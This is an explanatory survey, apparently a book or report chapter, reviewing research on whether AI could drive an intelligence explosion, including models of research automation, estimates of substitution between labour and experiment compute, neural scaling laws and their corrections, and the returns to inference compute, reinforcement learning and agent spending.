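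Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time, so the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, has to shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling took two years, the faster AI would need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on, and the infinite series would be complete in four years.

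An asymptote also requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If the rounds do shrink quickly enough, a constant gain per round is sufficient.

Eth and Davidson considered AI that would shorten the rounds by speeding up the training of its own successors. Ord expects the rounds to stop getting shorter eventually, because each kind of improvement takes some minimum time. If each round adds a fixed percentage, he expects growth to accelerate while AI takes over the work and the rounds shorten. Once they can shorten no further, he expects growth to become a fast exponential and finally level off. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

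A fast takeoff is still possible, because it doesn't require an asymptote. If each round of improvement took the minimum time, say one week, and raised efficiency by 10%, efficiency would rise about 142-fold in a year. If each round took three months and brought the same gain, efficiency would rise by less than half.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research and divides the work into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that people have to do. In his model, capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for a software intelligence explosion,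 and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose first that efficiency soars while AI's share of the tasks stays at 90%. The remaining 10% is then a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, here a research task, can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, abundant work on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage on others at all, and research output can rise only tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, his formula gives a limit of about 370-fold, which can be raised only by automating more tasks.

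If AI learns to do more tasks but takes just as much computing power to run, the company has to spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks. If its chips can do the work of nine researchers for every human researcher it employs, total research output cannot exceed ten times what the people achieve alone, even if AI can do almost every task.

Each condition becomes a ratio like λ/β, which must be above one. Tadepalli's efficiency return is the simpler ratio. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that the next doubling requires.

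The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research people still have to do. He attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to software, because part of it came from larger training runs. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At that value, each doubling of research effort shrinks the share of work that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit on total research output about 11-fold.

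This part of the estimate rests on little data. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks in the suite that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the capability return to about 1.4, as would setting the elasticity to zero. Making both changes would lower it to about 0.5. The estimate also assumes a clean cut-off by task length, which is hard to reconcile with how uneven current models' abilities are. An AI that fails at a few short but essential tasks could delay research for much longer than its time horizon suggests.

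Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published evidence. Both returns were above one in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI's capability rose fast enough but its efficiency did not. The reverse was true in 7%, and neither return was high enough in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too focused on the past to support such an estimate.

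He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. He is also most uncertain about the rate of efficiency progress, because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

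A return of 1.07 would also produce only a very mild explosion. In the simpler model of the worked example, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last. A thousandfold gain would take 4.4 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. The same gain would take about two years at the top of Tadepalli's interval and about 120 years at the bottom. The width of the interval therefore matters much more for the speed of a takeoff than whether the best estimate is just above or below one.

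Two of the model's simplifications could make an explosion look less likely or less dramatic than it is. In the model, AI never automates all research tasks, although some experts expect nearly complete automation within a few years. The model also treats AI that becomes better than the best people at a task, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, as only doing the task more efficiently. The most important omission is the compute used for experiments, which AI research needs a great deal of. The model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, which could make an explosion look more likely or more dramatic than it is.

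### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Testing a new training method usually requires training models, which takes chips. If AI provided a million extra researchers but no extra chips, each would have a very small share of the compute for experiments. They might compensate by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu treat this too as a question of the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and experiment compute. If the elasticity is above one, labour can replace compute well enough that progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before. If it is below one, the fixed supply of compute limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If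 ideas did get easier to find in this way, a constant human staff could have produced an explosion without AI.

At exactly one, the outcome depends on how much each input contributes. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and λ is 0.6, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, meaning that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour replace each other easily, and a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

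Their second estimate uses the same data but suggests the opposite. It assumes that a useful experiment must be fairly close in size to the best current models, so experiments need more compute as those models grow. The input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the main models by the same factor.

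The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages and a rising share on compute. A unit of compute was becoming much cheaper, and spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper means using it in place of other things. But a near-frontier experiment was becoming more expensive, even relative to wages, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises usually do so because they can't do without it.

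Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They have better data for the first, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the main models should not have changed the result, and it changed the result a great deal.

The second estimate has a serious weakness, which they acknowledge. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so the second version's very close fit is weak evidence that it is correct.

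The first estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, and most of the results were similar. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave 2.30, and using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49. But calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, though by their own condition a value below one would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find. The second estimate was close to zero or negative in every version.

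A company that can predict a large model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant, in which case it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. But if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions, the number of useful experiments would grow even if the number of chips did not, and the limit would rise with it.

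## Training experiments: what more parameters, data and compute buy

Developers can forecast the results of a large training run from small ones because a model's error falls in a regular way as its size, training text and compute grow. In a scaling experiment, they train dozens or hundreds of models that differ in these quantities, test each one on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve also holds for much larger models, developers can use it to predict a larger model's error before paying to train it.

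### What loss measures

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, 2.30 if it gave it 10%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text the model wasn't trained on, and a lower average means better predictions.

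No model could bring the average loss down to zero, because even a reader who knew every fact of geography and history would have to guess what comes after "she was born in". Any body of text therefore has a floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would have.

### The two best-known laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. The shape of a network turned out to matter little. Making it deeper or wider with the same number of parameters changed the loss by only a few percent. Size, data and compute mattered much more, and each followed a power law as long as the other two were plentiful:

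- L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>
- L = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>
- L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in units of 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Under a power law, each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage, about 5% for parameters. These gains are small, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the laws became influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their largest runs, though they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

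Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made a model 5.5 times as large and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, an existing model that used the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

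They fitted one equation to all their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.69 is the estimated floor on the loss. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from having limited text.

This fit contained an error because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the equation again. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. The published equation implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself.

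### A million times the compute, or ninety

With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute (2<sup>1/0.05</sup>), or 1,048,576 times as much. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, Ord argues, mainly from this figure, that scaling is far less efficient than its reputation suggests. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computation it needs grows nearly that fast. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) makes a similar argument from physics. Standard grid methods for solving physical equations have an exponent of about 2, so doubling the number of grid points removes three-quarters of the error. By that standard, the paper calls an exponent of 0.1 "simply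 unsustainable".

Hoffmann's equation gives a much smaller number, because it separates the floor from the excess loss, the part that a better model could remove. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer has to divide a given amount of compute between parameters (N) and text (D). Under the best division, both removable terms shrink at the same rate, and the excess loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Halving the excess loss takes 2<sup>1/0.154</sup>, or about 90, times the compute. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found, the combined exponent is 0.178 and the figure falls to about 49 times. Moving both of their exponents up or down by one standard error gives a range of roughly 40 to 60 times.

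The smaller number does not mean that Hoffmann's equation is the more optimistic one. The corrected version gives these losses for models that divide their compute in the best way, with 49 times more compute in each row:

| Training compute (operations) | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 4.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.24 | 2.06 |
| 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.12 | 1.94 |
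| 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.06 | 1.88 |

The excess loss halves each time, but the total loss falls by 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Kaplan's law would predict an 18% fall each time. Halving a total loss of 2.31 on this text is impossible, because the result would be below the floor. So Ord is right that, judged by total loss, Hoffmann's results look even worse than Kaplan's.

The two laws fit together better than the gap between a million and ninety suggests. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the corrected Hoffmann curve has a slope of 0.05 at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, within the range of Kaplan's runs. Over a limited range, a curve that bends towards a floor can look like a shallow straight line. The halving that Ord reads off Kaplan's chart, from a loss of 6 to 3, took place between about 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so it is a poor guide to how much compute it takes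 to improve a modern model.

Excess loss is the better guide to ability because it measures what a model has yet to learn and leaves out the floor, the loss that no model could avoid. But researchers can only estimate the floor from the shape of the curve. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is half the excess loss in the table's last row. Even with a good fit, researchers cannot be very confident about how much the largest models have yet to learn.

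Ord thinks progress has been impressive per year but poor per dollar. He does not conclude that scaling has failed, and he thinks a model's practical value may rise much faster than its measured quality.

### Whether the laws still hold

The most demanding test is a forecast made before the training run. Marin, a project that develops models in the open, trained a series of small models, published a prediction of the final loss for one with 25 billion parameters, and then trained it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the result was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the large run took 300 times the compute of the runs behind the prediction. If the floor for Marin's text is close to Hoffmann's, this error is about 2% of the excess above the floor, which is still very accurate. The same approach works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small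 models of particle collisions and predicted five larger ones to within 1%, the largest with 113 times the compute.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey which found that many published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that laws fitted to small models are unreliable.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports a curve that extends further, up to a model trained with 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Loss was still falling, but by a smaller percentage than before. On private computer code, the last tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 4%, compared with about 8% per tenfold increase in the step before it. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, the figures were 9% and 14%. A floor on the loss would produce this pattern, but there are too few runs to show where the floor is.

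These experiments show no sign of diminishing returns in the sense that *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* prefers, which is a result worse than the known law predicts. But they don't cover the largest models. Ord puts the training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than ten times that of the largest run on Magic's curve, and the developers of the biggest models rarely publish their curves.

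### From loss to ability

No point on the loss scale marks human-level ability. The first row of the table corresponds to a model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%, and the last row to one that gives it 15%. A perfect predictor would give it only 16%. Most of what anyone would call intelligence therefore has to fit within the six percentage points between a weak model and a perfect one.

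Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Magic took the two largest models on its curve, trained them further on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and gave them 400 unpublished competition problems. The larger model, whose loss on mathematics was 9% lower, solved 72% of the problems, compared with 31% for the smaller one. Part of that gap may come from the reinforcement learning, because Magic set its length in proportion to each model's pretraining compute, which gave the larger model ten times as much.

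One reason for such jumps is that small errors add up over a long task, as in the earlier example of the 100-step job. Another is that many tests give no credit for nearly right answers. In Marin's series, models trained with less than about 10<sup>21</sup> operations scored close to chance on standard tests, even as the probability they gave to the correct answers rose smoothly. Judging by the scores alone, the extra compute would have seemed to make no difference. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them into scores using a curve fitted to other models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* instead models task accuracy directly, and finds that a law with two fitted constants describes it for models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of text to parameters.

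These findings make ability more predictable than it once seemed, at least on existing tests. But they concern averages, and *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) points out that an average loss can hide faster progress in some areas than in others. In Magic's results, for example, its training method needed about 120 times less compute than the one used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, to reach the same loss on computer science papers, but only about 21 times less on mathematics papers.

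### Tests with a maximum score

Scores on percentage tests can mislead in the opposite way, because they level off near the maximum even if ability is still rising. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, against their training compute. The curve reaches 90% at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and levels off near 95%. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute is 12 percentage points around the 90% mark, 3 at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and less than 1 beyond 10<sup>27</sup>. Shukla takes 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone will not reach AGI affordably.

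Shukla's evidence is too thin to show whether or where the gains from scaling level off. He chose an S-shaped curve, which levels off whatever the data, and anchored it on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. He reports that several other families of curve gave similar results at high compute, but the ones he names also level off. He also took his compute exponent, 0.34, from Hoffmann's equation, where it is the exponent for parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.154.

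Even if the curve were right, it would only describe performance on the test. A model that scores 95% may still lack some ability, or the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Shukla estimates that going from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of wrong answers, would take 5.6 times the compute, whereas halving the excess loss takes 49 or 90 times.

An older projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has the same ambiguity. In it, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise the share to 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. That last step would halve the failure rate, from 20% to 10%, but cost a thousand times as much. The best results had already exceeded these figures when CSET published them,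 because people had found better ways to use existing models.

### Error rates and the number of nines

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about returns to scale. It starts from a simplified model in which an answer consists of many tokens and is right only if every token is right. When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to the excess loss, so halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. Engineers often describe high reliability by its number of nines, so a system that is right 99% of the time has two nines and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three.

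Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, any mistake ruins the task, and each new model has 90 times the compute of the last:

| Relative compute | Accuracy per step | Number of nines | Steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2.0 | 69 |
| 90 | 99.5% | 2.3 | 138 |
| 8,100 | 99.75% | 2.6 | 277 |
| 729,000 | 99.875% | 2.9 | 554 |

Accuracy rises by half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth. Each time, the number of nines rises by 0.3 and the length of task the model can handle doubles. Each step therefore adds more task length, which is what METR's time horizons measure, than all the earlier steps together. Judged by accuracy alone, scaling would seem nearly finished.

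All three measures still show diminishing returns in the mildest sense, and doubling the task length is a small gain for 90 times the compute. But only accuracy approaches a ceiling, so only accuracy could support the view that AI will stay near the level of one person.

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether a developer with a fixed budget can catch up with one whose spending keeps growing exponentially, if both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum. On measures without one, it persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. Chess shows both outcomes. Programs can keep getting stronger against one another, but any cheap smartphone now beats the world champion, so programs' results against people have levelled off well above the human level and more compute no longer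 improves them.

The right measure depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one engineer who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, and another who wants to hand over the longest possible job. The second engineer's measure seems more relevant to the question of a takeoff, because AI research consists largely of long projects. But the table makes the measures look more neatly linked than they are, because it assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the whole job. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, and they repeat others however many times they try.

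### The supply of text

All these calculations assume that training text grows along with compute. Kaplan and colleagues used at most 23 billion tokens. By Magic's count, DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion, about 1,400 times as many. By one of Hoffmann's methods, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and a model with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion.

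Hoffmann's equation, with the corrected constants, also gives an idea of what happens if the text runs out. A model that made the best use of 33 trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and have an excess loss of about 0.05. About half of that excess comes from the limited text, so adding parameters alone could never cut it by much more than half, however much compute a developer had.

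Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. This saves compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the design uses data less efficiently, which would bring the limit closer.

Developers can also train on the same text several times, or have a model rephrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a scaling law to both methods. In its experiments, which included models trained on the same text 64 times, models with the same loss did equally well on tasks whether they had learned from repeated or rephrased text. A law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. That is accurate enough to be useful at small scale but would be too rough for the largest models, since the last two 49-fold increases in compute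 in the earlier table changed the total loss by only 6% and 3%. Hoffmann's equation describes one kind of training on one kind of text, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, which needs less human writing.

### Repeated doublings of efficiency

If each halving of the excess loss takes 49 or 90 times the compute, further halvings require more spending or cheaper compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as an abstract amount of work. The time and energy needed to do that work depend on chips, numerical precision, network design and software, and all of these can improve without changing the law.

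Lu then estimates how far the excess loss would fall over ten more years if the yearly budget of physical resources stayed the same. It would fall by 14% with no efficiency gains, 25% if efficiency doubled every two years, and 31% if it doubled every 16 months. These figures use an exponent of 0.063, much lower than the one in Hoffmann's equation. With the corrected value of 0.178, the reductions are 35%, 55% and 65%. Lu's formula also adds together the compute from all the years, as though developers trained a single model throughout.

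If budgets keep growing, efficiency doesn't have to keep doubling, but budgets can't make up the difference for long. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Four more increases of that size would multiply the cost by about 24 million if compute got no cheaper.

Training efficiency has been doubling quickly. Magic estimates that its training method became 505 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, which is nine doublings in about two years. Some of that gain was catching up, because the best open rival in its comparison was already 24 times more efficient than Magic's starting point. Magic's lead over the published state of the art is therefore about 21-fold.

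With the corrected exponent, a gain of 505 times is worth only about 1.6 halvings of the excess loss, and the next halving still takes 49 times more compute. Ord objects to relying on better algorithms because they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor and leave its steep growth unchanged. Fogelson and colleagues cite contrary evidence that much of the progress in algorithms has been greater at larger scale, which amounts to raising the exponent. Even a small rise would matter a great deal, since going from 0.154 to 0.178 lowers the increase in compute needed for each halving from 90 times to 49.

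## Experiments that spend more on each task, with people as the yardstick

Scaling laws describe the returns to spending more on training. Developers can also use more compute each time a trained model works on a task. Researchers usually measure this inference compute in tokens, because a model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes.

A model can use extra tokens to reason before it answers, writing out intermediate steps and going back when one fails. An agent, which is a model that can run programs and use other tools, can also test its work and fix it. Or a developer can run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300.

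Making more attempts at a problem is useful only if the right answer can be recognised among them. In a 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR cites an experiment in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew roughly 10,000-fold. But where no program could check the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

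The review also reports that AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, solved almost no problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. That is about 5 points for each tenfold increase in tries, which is close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis for the number of tries. The first thousand tries added about 15 points and the next 15 points took another 999,000, so each later try added about a thousandth as much on average. Returns diminish with each extra try, though each doubling of the number of tries still adds about the same amount.

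### What larger budgets buy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured such curves for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with much larger budgets than tests usually allow. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one run. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary and continued. In half of the runs on the five tests below, models received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

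| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
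| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others so that the tests can be compared. Gains were small on both TerminalBench and HealthBench, but the budget rose by only about a third for TerminalBench and 625-fold for HealthBench. HealthBench was the only test on which every model had clearly levelled off. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The mathematics figure is the least certain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

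The scores count a run as successful if any of its answers was right, so they apply in practice only if the user can tell which one that was. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and 9 when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most where a task gives the model a way to search, revise and check its work. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related research, adds that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Much of the work people do has these problems with feedback.

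McFadyen and colleagues also asked what newer models do better. A newer model might solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, which is a gain in efficiency, or solve tasks that its predecessors could not, which the researchers call reach. If models gained only efficiency, the same level of performance would take fewer tokens but the plateau would never rise, so the successors of a model that levelled off below human level would also level off below it.

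Newer models solved more tasks on all six tests in this part of the study. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least two runs. Among the tasks they could solve, newer models succeeded more consistently on five of the six tests and used fewer tokens on four. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving up to larger budgets. An older model might have solved some of the harder tasks with a budget beyond the tested range, but that is less likely where its performance had already levelled off.

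On all five tests, newer models also tended to gain less from splitting a fixed token budget into several separate attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues replaced one long attempt with ten short ones, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. In mathematics it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse. The attempts were independent, so we can infer little from the result about agents that cooperate, but it suggests that a hundred isolated copies of a good model may be a poor substitute for one copy that works a hundred times as long.

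AISI also measured the effect of larger budgets by how long the tasks take people. On its hacking exercises, the best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. This time horizon requires success 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. Increasing the budget 20 times made the horizon about seven times longer, or 57% longer for each doubling. A less capable model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range.

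AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. It based this on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 hacking and software tasks. It puts the exponent at 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long would take five to ten times the tokens. AISI also gives round figures that imply a steeper rise, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. On either estimate, a low token budget rules out the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

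### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Models learned to use long reasoning well largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The returns to scaling up this training are in dispute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

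The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more of that training. A later chart for o1 and its successor, o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more inference.

Ord then compared inference and reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's rule would mean a million times more reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning had been good value only because companies started with so little of it. Using ten times more raises the total training bill by 9% if reinforcement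 learning starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 if the two start out costing the same. Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending equal amounts on each.

Ord also claims that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs. In one early case, most of the improvement came from reasoning for about 30 times as long. Training is a one-time cost, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Ord concludes that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and might now only be able to give models more time to reason.

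In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research organisation Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning works largely through longer outputs, but disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI allows that the trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on tests than in other uses.

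Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and plotted only a few points. It cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would cut the figure to 100, so Ord's estimate depends heavily on the slope, which better methods can change.

Epoch AI's argument is stronger on price and data quality. Falling prices do not answer Ord's point about intelligence, since they make a given ability cheaper without raising the limit. AISI's finding that newer models gain reach is more relevant to that point, and it includes models released after Ord wrote. But those models differ from earlier ones in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the study can't separate their effects.

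### What an hour of an agent's work costs

An AI agent's performance may rise with spending, but more slowly than a person's would. A METR chart compares the two by plotting the length of tasks completed against the cost of doing them. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the curves for AI agents rise and then flatten, while the human line keeps rising because eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one.

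The human line is straight partly by definition. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so paying someone for twice the time almost has to cover a task twice as long. The flattening of the agents' curves is a real finding, but some models gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, so they may have been making progress that the chart did not show.

Ord used the chart to work out what agents cost for each hour of human work they replaced. The engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near their limits, with Grok 4 reaching $13 an hour and o3 $350 on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240 in total, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute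 task, which cost about $10.

An agent also fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its time horizon. If a user could check each result and retry until one succeeded, with the same odds each time, a success would cost, on average, twice as much as an attempt. For o3 on a 90-minute task, that comes to about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

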